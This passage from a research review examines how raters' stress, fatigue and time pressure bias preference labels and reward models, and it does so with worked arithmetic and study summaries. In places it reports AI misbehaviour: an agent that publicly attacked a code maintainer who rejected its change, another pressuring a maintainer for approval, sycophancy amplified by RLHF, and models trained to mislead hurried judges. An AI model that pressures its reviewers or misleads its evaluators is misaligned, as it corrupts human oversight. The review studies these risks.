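These experiments come closer to AI evaluation than most research on pressure, because the participants were online crowd workers who had to decide whether an AI was right. Unlike evaluators who compare two plausible essays, though, they worked on puzzles with a best answer that anyone could find by following the rules. Participants who followed bad advice more than others in the first half of a session also tended to do so in the second half, with or without timers.

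### Ten minutes or thirty

Many evaluation tasks involve a lot of reading. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a problem of this kind. Each participant acted as a city council member and had to write an essay about whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. They had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder.

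Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average. The researchers also varied access to a chatbot that could answer questions about the documents. Some people had it for the first third of the session, some for the last third, some throughout and some never. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how trustworthy a source was, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

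| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People without the chatbot scored less than half as much with 10 minutes as with 30. Having the chatbot from the start made up only about a quarter to a third of that loss, and it removed most of the benefit of extra time. With 30 minutes instead of 10, people without the chatbot produced 2.1 more arguments that were not in any chatbot response, compared with 0.07 more for people who had it throughout. The pairwise differences among the four 30-minute groups were too small to be statistically reliable, but the overall reversal between short and long sessions was clear.

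Participants with less time were also worse at judging sources. Depending on their chatbot access, those with 10 minutes correctly rated the trustworthiness of 28% to 36% of the documents, while those with 30 minutes correctly rated 34% to 44%. Unread documents counted as wrong answers, so part of this gap probably comes from skipped reading. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, which suggests that asking raters whether they had enough time to think would be an unreliable check.

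Zhi and colleagues tested people writing an essay from seven documents, not raters picking the better of two responses. But the NVIDIA project bans its raters from asking a language model for help, so they most resemble the group in the bottom row. A strict time limit could make such raters much less accurate. Allowing a chatbot might recover some of the lost accuracy, but the labels would then partly record the chatbot's reading of the responses.

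### Stress in the laboratory

Researchers who study stress usually have to cause it. In the most common method, the Trier Social Stress Test, volunteers give a speech and do mental arithmetic aloud in front of unsupportive judges. In another, they hold a hand in ice-cold water. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 such studies with 2,486 participants to examine how stress affects three abilities that people use to control their thinking.

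Stress impaired working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and update it, by 0.20 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.33). An average stressed person would score at about the 42nd percentile of an unstressed group. The impairment was 0.30 standard deviations on tasks with a heavy memory load and close to zero on easier ones. Stress also reduced cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between rules or ways of thinking, by 0.30 standard deviations (interval 0.02 to 0.58), but that estimate comes from only six studies and 280 people.

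The third ability, inhibition, did not change reliably overall. When Shields and colleagues split it in two, they found that stressed people were worse at ignoring irrelevant information, by 0.21, and better at holding back a habitual response, by 0.30. Dang (2017), in a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argued that the team had put several tests in the wrong category, which would make the split misleading. Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the categories as based on earlier research. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* also challenges the flexibility result, reporting a short-lived improvement in task-switching where that result would predict a decline.

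A rater who has to remember the first long response while reading the second may be doing the kind of memory-heavy work that stress disrupts. This is an extrapolation from laboratory tests, which often use strings of letters or numbers that disappear from the screen, whereas a rater can usually scroll back. The meta-analysis also covers only acute stress, from a single recent event. Researchers can't ethically keep volunteers worried about money for months, so they can learn little from experiments about the chronic stress that insecure work may cause.

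Stress affects decisions less consistently than it affects memory. A meta-analysis by Starcke and Brand combined 32 studies with 1,829 participants. According to *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* (Dreyer, Stephen and colleagues, 2022), it found that stress increased risk-taking by 0.26 standard deviations in tasks where taking risks loses money over time. The effect in other tasks was 0.01. Stress therefore doesn't seem to make people take more risks in general. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* (Kluwe-Schiavon, Viola and colleagues, 2017) describes two explanations that Starcke and Brand offered. Stressed people may be drawn to large immediate rewards and neglect possible losses, or they may choose unsystematically, before considering all the options.

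The second explanation would be more worrying for evaluators, because it concerns how people decide and could apply to any comparison. The first applies only when there is a tempting reward, and many evaluation tasks have none except the relief of getting through a queue.

In their own experiment, Dreyer and colleagues had half of 80 students give a speech about their own death, subtract 17 repeatedly from 2,043 in front of judges and then put an arm in ice water. Afterwards all 80 played a card game in which the decks with the biggest wins lose money in the long run. Stressed students whose cortisol rose a lot chose more safely than the unstressed students, while those whose cortisol rose little did not. The average effect from the meta-analysis would have been a poor prediction for either group. Someone who read in a log that a rater had been through something stressful could not tell from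 that which way the rater's judgments had moved.

### Knowing when one is wrong

A stressed rater may also become worse at judging which of their own answers to trust. In *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out*, Reyes, Silva and colleagues (2015) put 120 Chilean students through the Trier test and measured their cortisol. A year later they brought back 27 of them, nine each with high, medium and low cortisol responses. The students saw two brief displays of striped patches, said which display contained a patch with stronger contrast and rated their confidence.

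All three groups answered about 83% of the trials correctly, and their average confidence was close to that figure. They differed in how closely their confidence followed their accuracy. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 78% of the time in the low-cortisol group, 73% in the medium group and 68% in the high group. The figure would be 50% if confidence were unrelated to accuracy.

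The study's design does not fully support the claim in the paper's subtitle that stress impairs this kind of self-knowledge. Reyes and colleagues compared people who had reacted strongly to stress a year earlier with people who had not. The only stressor they introduced in the second session was a mild interruption, which everyone experienced. Heart-rate readings suggest that the strong reactors were also more stressed in the first half of that session, but the groups could differ in other lasting ways, and each group had only nine people.

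If the finding does hold for raters, it would matter wherever a label records how sure someone is. Stress could make raters' "much better" and "slightly better" labels less informative, even if they still chose the better response just as often. A project that gave extra weight to strong preferences would then give some of that weight to mistakes.

### Choices that did not change

Some well-known biases in human choice, including the framing effect, remain steady under threat. Robinson, Bond and Roiser (2015), in *The impact of threat of shock on the framing effect*, offered 83 people a choice between a sure amount of money and a gamble with the same expected value. They described the same sure amount sometimes as a gain ("keep" part of the sum) and sometimes as a loss ("lose" the rest). People gambled 54% of the time with the loss wording and 37% with the gain wording.

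The threat of shock raised anxiety as intended, with participants rating theirs 6 out of 10 under threat and 2 when safe. Threat did not change the framing effect, which is the gap between choices under the two wordings, and the data favored no influence by a factor of 7.6. Threat did make people choose faster when the options were worded as gains. In a second task, 36 people chose between money now and money later, and threat again did not change their choices, with odds of more than 150 to 1 against an effect. Two earlier studies did find more cautious financial choices under threat of shock, but Robinson and colleagues note that one used threats lasting only about five seconds and the other found the effect only in people with few anxiety symptoms.

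A later meta-analysis, *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024), combined 11 studies that had induced stress by other methods and also found no effect on patience. On average, stressed people were 0.18 standard deviations more willing to wait for a larger sum, but the interval runs from 0.57 more willing to 0.20 less willing, which is too wide to rule out a modest effect in either direction. The meta-analysis is therefore weaker evidence of no change than its title implies.

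An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies had concluded that stress makes people a good deal less patient. Forbes and colleagues point out that only a minority of those studies actually induced stress. Many used questionnaires about stress in people's lives, and people with hard lives may have good reasons to want their money now. Studies of raters could easily make the same mistake. If raters who report more stress give different labels, they may also differ in income, hours or the kind of work they get, and relieving the stress might not change their labels.

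Money choices like these reveal preferences and have no correct answer, so they resemble some preference labels more closely than a memory test does. On this evidence, fear may well worsen a rater's memory of what they have just read without changing their preferences. But no one in these experiments compared AI responses, and the null results concern only two biases.

### Do threatened people fall back on habit?

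In 1981 the organizational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that threat makes people, groups and organizations rigid, an idea known as the threat-rigidity thesis. They argued that threatened people take in less information and rely on well-practiced responses. This can work well if the danger is familiar but badly if it is new. The thesis seems especially relevant to AI oversight, where a reviewer may face an unfamiliar kind of failure at a tense moment.

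The loss of flexibility in Shields's meta-analysis supports the thesis. So does the poorer working memory, since people who can hold less in mind will probably consider less. Other results count against it. The same meta-analysis found that stressed people got better at stopping a habitual response, which should be harder if they were falling back on habit. Forbes and colleagues also mention a replication study that failed to find more habitual behavior after acute stress, and Robinson and colleagues conclude in their review that threat of shock harms working memory but leaves planning intact. The claim that stressed people take in less information therefore has more support than the claim that they fall back on habit, and neither effect has been strong enough in individuals to predict what a particular reviewer will do.

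Even if threat does push people toward their practiced responses, it could make reviewers either stricter or more lenient. A programmer who approves 97% of an agent's requests has practiced approving, while a safety rater trained mostly on harmful examples has practiced objecting. To test the idea on evaluators, researchers would first have to establish each person's usual response, as Andersson and colleagues did with the Swedish nurses, and then see whether people choose it more often under threat.

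### Threats from an employer, from content and from the system

The source of a threat affects what a person can do to escape it. A reviewer threatened by an employer can often escape by giving the judgment the employer seems to want, so the threat can alter judgments even if the reviewer feels no stress.

Signal detection theory shows how large the change might be. A reviewer who wants to limit the consequences of errors sets the criterion by weighing how bad a mistaken objection would be against how bad a missed problem would be. The fresh reviewer from the earlier example has a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion. If a colleague is punished for delaying a launch, and a mistaken objection then seems 2.7 times as bad as before, the reviewer's best criterion rises by ln(2.7)/2, or about half a standard deviation. This lowers the catch rate from 84% to 69%. If the employer punishes missed problems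 instead, the same calculation makes the reviewer stricter.

The experiments with speeches, ice water and shocks don't test this prediction, because the volunteers had nothing to gain by giving a dishonest answer. It rests on theory and on the ordinary observation that people respond to consequences. If it is right, calming a frightened reviewer may not help, because the reviewer may already understand the situation well.

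Disturbing content is different because raters have to look at it to judge it, so approving or rejecting it doesn't spare them from it. According to a leading theory that Shields and colleagues discuss, stress directs a person's limited mental resources toward its source. If so, a rater worried about a manager would focus less on the response on the screen, while a rater reading a graphic description would focus on the description, perhaps at the expense of the other things the instructions ask about.

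Some evidence suggests that threat also changes what people see. Robinson and colleagues report that volunteers recognized fearful faces faster under threat of shock than when they were safe. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, a study of military personnel, cites research in which people under the same threat read surprised faces, which are ambiguous, more negatively. A rater who feels threatened might similarly read an ambiguous chatbot reply as threatening. This would need testing, since judging a conversation takes much longer than recognizing an expression.

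The system under review can also be a source of threat. In 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into a shared program, much as a reviewer decides which of an agent's actions to approve. The UK AI Security Institute reported the same year that an agent had pressed a maintainer for approval.

This kind of pressure depends directly on the verdict, unlike pressure from a harsh manager or an upsetting text. A reviewer can avoid the attack by approving the code, and the more likely an agent is to retaliate, the stronger the reason to approve its work. If reviewers gave in even occasionally, their errors would favor the systems that most need checking. These incidents show that agents can pressure reviewers, but not how often reviewers yield. To find out, researchers could have an agent submit the same flawed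 change to two groups of maintainers, accepting refusals politely in one group and responding with public criticism in the other. They could then compare how many people in each group reject the agent's next flawed change.

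## How a rater's state reaches the trained model

A tired or hurried rater supplies only a small part of a preference dataset, so their errors affect the trained model only if other people's labels don't cancel them out. This is the third premise of the argument, and simple arithmetic can test much of it.

The Bradley–Terry formula can include a rater's state if each response has a separate score for each state s:

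P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk model rater state bias in a dataset that mixes labels raters gave in many different states. The reward model has only one score per response, so it fits the average of the label probabilities across those states. That average depends on whether the states push raters in the same direction or in different ones.

### Random error

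In the simplest case, a tired rater stops reading and guesses. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater as either judging a comparison carefully or choosing at random. The paper names exhaustion and lack of expertise as causes of poor labels and cites reports of noise above 20% in many datasets, but it doesn't estimate how much of that noise comes from tiredness.

Suppose careful raters prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, but a fifth of all labels are random guesses. A then wins 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% of the comparisons. The reward model sets the score gap between A and B to the logarithm of the odds, which is ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05 instead of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. If raters guess equally often on every kind of prompt, all the gaps shrink, but the preferred response in each pair still scores higher. The developer can make up for most of the loss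 by collecting at least 50% more labels and training the AI harder on the scores.

Mood swings in both directions have a similar effect. If a rater's gap between A and B is one point wider than usual on half of days and one point narrower on the rest, A wins 92% of comparisons on the wide days and 60% on the narrow ones. The average is 76%, which gives a fitted gap of 1.13, smaller than the rater's usual gap.

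In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how much random error a reward model can tolerate. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of HH-RLHF, a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on held-out comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. A 10% swap is equivalent to replacing 20% of the labels with coin flips, because half of all coin flips match the careful choice. Halving the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses took a 16% swap for a small model and a 33% swap for a larger one, equivalent to about 33% and 65% coin flips.

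Swapping 30% of the labels had a less benign side effect, raising the correlation between a response's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.29. Random swaps weaken the evidence about quality without favoring long answers, so the model presumably relies more on cruder patterns such as length.

Raters probably guess more often on long tasks than on short ones, since someone with twenty minutes left in a shift is more likely to skim a 3,000-word comparison than a two-line one. If guesses make up 60% of the labels on long prompts and none on short ones, the same 80% preference produces a reward gap of 1.39 on short prompts and 0.49 on long ones. The AI then gets much weaker training on long tasks, where mistakes are also harder to notice, while the average quality of the labels may still look acceptable.

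Label noise lowers performance more on difficult tasks, even when the noise is spread evenly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that raising the share of random labels from 25% to 50% lowered a reward model's score on RewardBench from 0.804 to 0.757. RewardBench tests whether a reward model ranks the better response higher. The reasoning score fell from 0.722 to 0.619, while the safety score hardly changed (0.885 to 0.878).

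Wu found that swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The experiment overstates the effect of tiredness, because a rater who guesses gets about half of the close pairs wrong, and Wu reversed all of them.

Wu's starting data was not very clean, however. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used software to look for suspect labels in five datasets. It flagged between 1.4% and 48% of the labels in each dataset, with 39% flagged in HH-RLHF. Some of those may be sincere minority opinions, so the figures do not show how many labels came from tired people.

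### Systematic shift

Random error weakens the signal about quality. A systematic shift adds a false signal, because it pushes many labels in the same direction.

Suppose a share f of labels comes from raters in an altered state, such as strain or hurry, that makes them more likely to prefer response A to response B by δ. The average preference for A then rises by fδ. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15. If unaffected raters split evenly between A and B, A will win 50% + 0.2 × 15% = 53% of the comparisons in the dataset. The reward model then learns a score gap of ln(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12 between two responses that should score equally. Collecting ten million labels would make the 53% figure more precise but would not remove the bias.

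A gap of 0.12 looks harmless, but the next stage of training can enlarge its effect. Developers usually adjust the AI to raise its average score minus a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which is a charge for departing from the starting model. The penalty discourages strange text that happens to score well. If λ is the size of the charge (a different quantity from the cost of attention, which had the same symbol earlier), the ideal result is:

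new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(score/λ)

Dividing this expression for A by the one for B shows that an extra gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.12/λ), or about 3.3 when λ = 0.1. If the starting model produced A and B equally often, the trained model would then choose A 77% of the time.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that their values of f and δ are illustrative. The result depends heavily on them and on λ:

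| Share of labels affected (f) | Shift (δ) | Preference for A in the data | Extra score gap | Odds multiplied by, λ = 0.5 | Odds multiplied by, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 50.8% | 0.03 | 1.07 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 51% | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 53% | 0.12 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

The δ of 0.04 is based on the Swedish nurses' records. The largest effect on urgency consistent with those records, about 0.10 standard deviations, would move an evenly split choice by about four percentage points. Raters may differ from nurses, but a δ of 0.15 for ordinary fatigue is a bold guess. That value is easier to defend for time pressure. In the two experiments with alien patients, timers raised the share of bad AI advice that people followed by 0.18 and 0.05.

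The factor of 3.3 is small compared with the effect of a clear preference. At the same λ, training multiplies the odds of a response by about a million if raters prefer it 80% of the time. A lean of 0.12 will therefore almost never make a poor answer beat a clearly better one. It matters when raters would otherwise consider two answers about equal, and such answers probably differ mostly in tone, length or how much they comfort the user. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer replies that immediately validate a user's feelings, and they propose auditing AI outputs for this pattern.

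There is evidence that training amplifies a bias in the labels, though it concerns a different bias, sycophancy, which is the tendency of AI systems to agree with users' false beliefs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that light training increases sycophancy if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on preference labels.) They then took prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, taking more samples increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

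Their mathematics also implies that training changes a behavior very little if the starting model almost never shows it. For example, if A starts with a probability of 1%, multiplying its odds by 3.3 raises the probability to only about 3%.

Methods designed to handle noisy labels may not help when the labels shift systematically. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random label flips with length-dependent flips that favored shorter responses. Once the length-dependent flips reached 20%, a method that explicitly models noise did worse than the same kind of training without the noise model.

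In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a systematic shift in ratings barely affected the reward models, whose scores on one benchmark stayed between 0.647 and 0.673. So a systematic shift isn't always harmful. To do harm, it probably has to favor some feature of the responses, and a benchmark will detect the shift only if it tests for that feature.

### Shared error

A systematic shift does its damage even if every rater arrives at it independently. Raters who have the same schedule, manager or run of upsetting prompts may also make errors at the same time. Such shared error makes a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

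design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of people in a group, and ρ is the correlation between their answers, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if identical. Dividing the number of raters by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. Hiring ten times as many people into the same five groups would raise that figure only to 50. No one has directly measured ρ among preference raters, so 0.1 is another illustrative value.

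Correlation by itself does not change the expected average, but it makes the average less reliable. If preferences are evenly split, the typical error with 1,000 independent raters is about 1.6 percentage points. With the equivalent of 48 independent raters, it is about 7 points, more than twice the systematic shift in the example above.

Shared error also weakens majority votes. If five reviewers choosing between two options are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. If all five instead guess at random during the same fifth of the time, perhaps on night shifts, and are 87.5% accurate otherwise, each is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 89% of the time. That is about as accurate as three independent reviewers. Adding people from the same shifts could never raise this above 90%, because the majority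 would still be right only half the time when everyone is guessing.

When the five reviewers all guess, it shows up as lower agreement. They would be unanimous in only 6% of cases, compared with 51% while alert. But if a shared state makes them all lean toward the same answer, they will agree more often, and a developer may mistake the agreement for quality.

### An experiment with time-limited judges

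In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on an imperfect reward makes an AI better at its task or only at convincing people. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They asked people to check outputs from before and after the training, allowing 3 minutes for each story question and 10 for each program.

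| Task | Source of the training scores | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Story questions | Reward model trained on general preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | Two simple automatic tests | 30% | 48% |

The answers hardly became more accurate. The judges don't seem to have become careless, since they used the full three minutes on story questions both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on programs afterward.

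The time limits applied only to these final checks. People without a time limit made the judgments behind the first reward model in the table, and the programs were scored automatically during training. The experiment therefore could not show that hurried labels produce a misleading AI. At most, it suggested that training on imperfect scores can produce answers that fool people who are short of time. Without an untimed comparison group, it could not show how much the time limits contributed.

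Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on that conclusion too, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the training process had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never received the stories. The AI therefore had little chance to learn which answers were true, and could improve mainly by sounding convincing.

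Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. With the newer model, scores no longer rose while accuracy fell, even when the stories remained cut, so the missing text may not fully explain the original result. Wen's team defended the limited information as realistic for human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues still think the underlying risk is plausible, but the rise in wrongly approved answers is now poor evidence about ordinary training.

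### More data, later training and AI judges

Distressed or exhausted raters have little effect on the trained model if such states are rare. If these states are a normal part of the job, collecting more labels from the same job won't dilute their effect, because the new labels will contain the same share of affected ones. The calculation of fδ already accounts for dilution by unaffected labels. When 20% of labels are affected, the other 80% reduce a shift of 0.15 to 0.03. If only 1% are affected, the extra score gap is 0.006, and the odds rise by 6% at λ = 0.1.

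According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters also tend to favor text that has a high probability under the starting model, even when both responses are equally correct. This preference for conventional answers can persist however much data is collected, because even a reward model that estimates the raters' preferences perfectly can preserve it.

Later rounds of training, often with different raters, might also remove a shift. In the ideal formula, each round multiplies the odds left by the previous one. If A and B score equally in a later round, the factor of 3.3 remains. A second round with the same lean would raise it to about 11, and one with an equal and opposite lean would cancel it. Real training only approximates the formula, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they don't know how well a shift persists.

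The rounds may also be less separate than they seem. The final training stage of Tülu 3, a family of openly released models, uses automatic checks instead of new preference labels. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the component that predicts future scores in that stage starts from a reward model trained on preference data.

Replacing raters with an AI judge removes long shifts and fear of a manager. Shapira and colleagues think their findings support using feedback from explicit rules or AI oversight to avoid inheriting raters' biases. Whether an AI judge avoids those biases depends on how its developers trained it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inevitably inherit the biases and inconsistencies in them. A judge trained on the dataset in which A wins 53% of the time would learn the average lean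 toward A and apply it regardless of the time of day.

An AI judge could then pass this bias to other models without human raters, making its origin harder to trace. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for this in Tülu 3, because OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied some of its preference ratings.

AI judges also have faults. In another of Wu's experiments, 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, chose between two responses and then read a message urging them to reconsider. The median model switched 91% of the time. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a bias related to response length in three of four AI judges and warned that measuring only agreement with human preferences can hide such differences between judges.

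### Why held-out labels miss the problem

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out labels, set aside before training. This can reveal that a model has merely memorized its training data, but it can't reveal a bias that the held-out labels share. In the 53% example, a reward model that has absorbed the bias ranks A above B and agrees with 53% of the held-out labels. A model without the bias favors neither response and agrees with 50%, so the developer would choose the biased one. On labels from unaffected raters, both models would agree 50% of the time.

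Splitting the data differently does not help if every label comes from the same people under the same conditions. The developer needs some judgments made under other conditions, or cases with known answers.

Even testing a reward model on unaffected labels may not reveal much of the problem. Wu left the test labels unaltered, and noise equivalent to replacing 20% of the training labels with coin flips lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Even when a model was trained on pure noise, its own scores for the responses it picked rose with the number of candidates. A reward model trained on the original labels scored those picks no higher than random ones.

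## Evidence from preference labels and the conditions of labeling work

To tell whether tiredness or hurry has altered real training data, researchers need to know who gave each label and when, and ideally whether the label was right. They can't tell from simulated label noise. One project logged the time of every label as people judged the sentiment of tweets. That task is simpler than choosing between AI responses but raises many of the same problems.

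### Falling agreement over ten weeks

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, which is spoken in South Africa and Botswana. The students could label each tweet positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After practicing on 65 tweets, each student labeled seven batches of 500 at their own pace between mid-March and late May.

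The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is how often two annotators give a tweet the same label, and k is the number of labels available. Random guessing gives a κ of about 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. With five labels, the first batch's κ of 0.92 means that two students agreed on about 94% of tweets. By the seventh batch, κ had fallen to 0.60, or agreement on about 68% of tweets. It fell most between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64).

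The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9, with a clear trend in two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues see this as a sign of labeling on autopilot.

But run length also depends on how often a person uses each label. If tweets arrive in random order and a student gives label i to a share pᵢ of them, the average run length is 1/(1 − Σpᵢ²). The mix in the finished dataset (15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral) gives an average of about 1.6. A student who read every tweet carefully but had come to label 60% of them neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average about 1.9. Longer runs could therefore come from a broader idea of what counts as neutral.

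The time between the three students' labels for the same tweet predicted whether they agreed, but their labeling speed was a poor predictor. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the biggest speed-up came early, while agreement was still high. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about.

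| Time between first and last label | Tweets | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

### Exams, drifting standards and working side by side

Abdulmumin and colleagues compared the dates with the university calendar. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the seventh ran into the end of the semester. The average gap between the first and last label on a tweet was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. The logs record only when the students worked. Exams may have made them tired or hurried, but may also have just spread the work across more days.

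The annotators' standards could also have drifted. Their most common disagreement was between negative and neutral (1,448 cases), followed by positive and neutral (420). Political comment in Setswana is often indirect, so it is hard to distinguish reporting bad news from criticizing someone. If three alert people each changed how they made that distinction a little over ten weeks, they would agree less and less. Abdulmumin and colleagues report in one place that confusion between negative and neutral grew in the later batches, and in another that disagreement rose across all the labels. Drift in how the annotators separated negative from neutral would explain the first pattern better than the second.

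The κ of 0.98 may come from the students talking to each other. At 9 to 20 seconds a tweet, people who start at different times or work at slightly different speeds will soon be more than a minute apart. Yet all three students labeled 901 tweets within a minute of each other, so they were probably working in the same session and perhaps in the same room. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still have talked. Agreement dropped to 0.80 as soon as the gap passed one minute, then stayed there for gaps of up to a day. If similar energy levels explained the agreement, it should have declined over hours, whereas talking about a tweet would help only while the students were looking at the same one. With only 120 tweets in the second group, this is suggestive at best. If the students did confer, the researchers' advice to hold live group sessions would raise agreement without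 necessarily making the labels more accurate.

A move from working together to working days apart could account for nearly all of the fall from 0.92 to 0.60. Something else may also have gone wrong in the late batches, which supplied many of the tweets labeled more than a day apart, and lowered the average for that group. The released timestamps could be used to compare short and long gaps within the same batch, which would help separate these explanations. For now, fatigue is one of several plausible causes, and the study has no correct answers to check the labels against, so it is unclear whether they got worse or only more varied.

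### People who contradict themselves

Contradictions within one person's answers are harder to attribute to values than disagreements between people are. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such contradictions in PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The matching was looser in PluriHarms because nobody had rated the same prompt twice.

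In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the AI model were identical. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", which are answers from people who have no real opinion but have to enter something. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot, such as when a chatbot's refusal to judge a celebrity seems balanced one day and evasive the next.

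To study the effect on a dataset's final labels, they used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes and calculated, for each person and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. People with below-median ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than people with higher ratios. The researchers then simulated a small labeling project by repeatedly drawing five people for each prompt and taking the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". They report that filtering out the more inconsistent people flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

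That percentage is hard to interpret. The paper's appendix gives counts instead. The verdict flipped on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. Some prompts divide people almost evenly, so removing half of the raters at random would probably flip a few verdicts too. Comparing these counts with those from random halves would show how much of the change comes from inconsistency.

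The ratio also penalizes some careful judgments. A rater who gives 90 to a request for bomb-making instructions and 10 to a question about the history of gunpowder is making a sensible distinction, but has high variance within the weapons theme, while a rater who gives 90 to every weapons prompt has none. The more permissive raters in PluriHarms may have been erratic, or may have been better at telling prompts apart.

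Neither measure is strong evidence about fatigue. A tired person might score the same greeting 10 and then 100, but so might a bored person, or an alert one who sees no meaningful way to grade a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't be the whole explanation, because the contradictions depended on wording and subject and persisted among people who passed attention checks. This is a good argument against constant carelessness but a weaker one against fatigue, since a person can pass a check early in a session and be worn out by the end.

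Lasting traits such as age, education and politics explained very little of the inconsistency in PluriHarms. In the study's statistical model, the theme of the prompts accounted for about half of the variation in the ratio, and unexplained differences between people accounted for about a tenth. Passing states could explain some of that tenth, but the subject matter seems to be more important. To show an effect of fatigue, a study would have to find that people contradict themselves more often late in a session than early in it, on comparable items.

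### Crowd workers who kept going for months

The largest study of crowd workers' accuracy over time found almost no decline. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analyzed about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The study divided each person's time on a task, from the first item to the last, into equal portions and compared accuracy at the start and the end. The figures cover people who completed at least 100 tasks.

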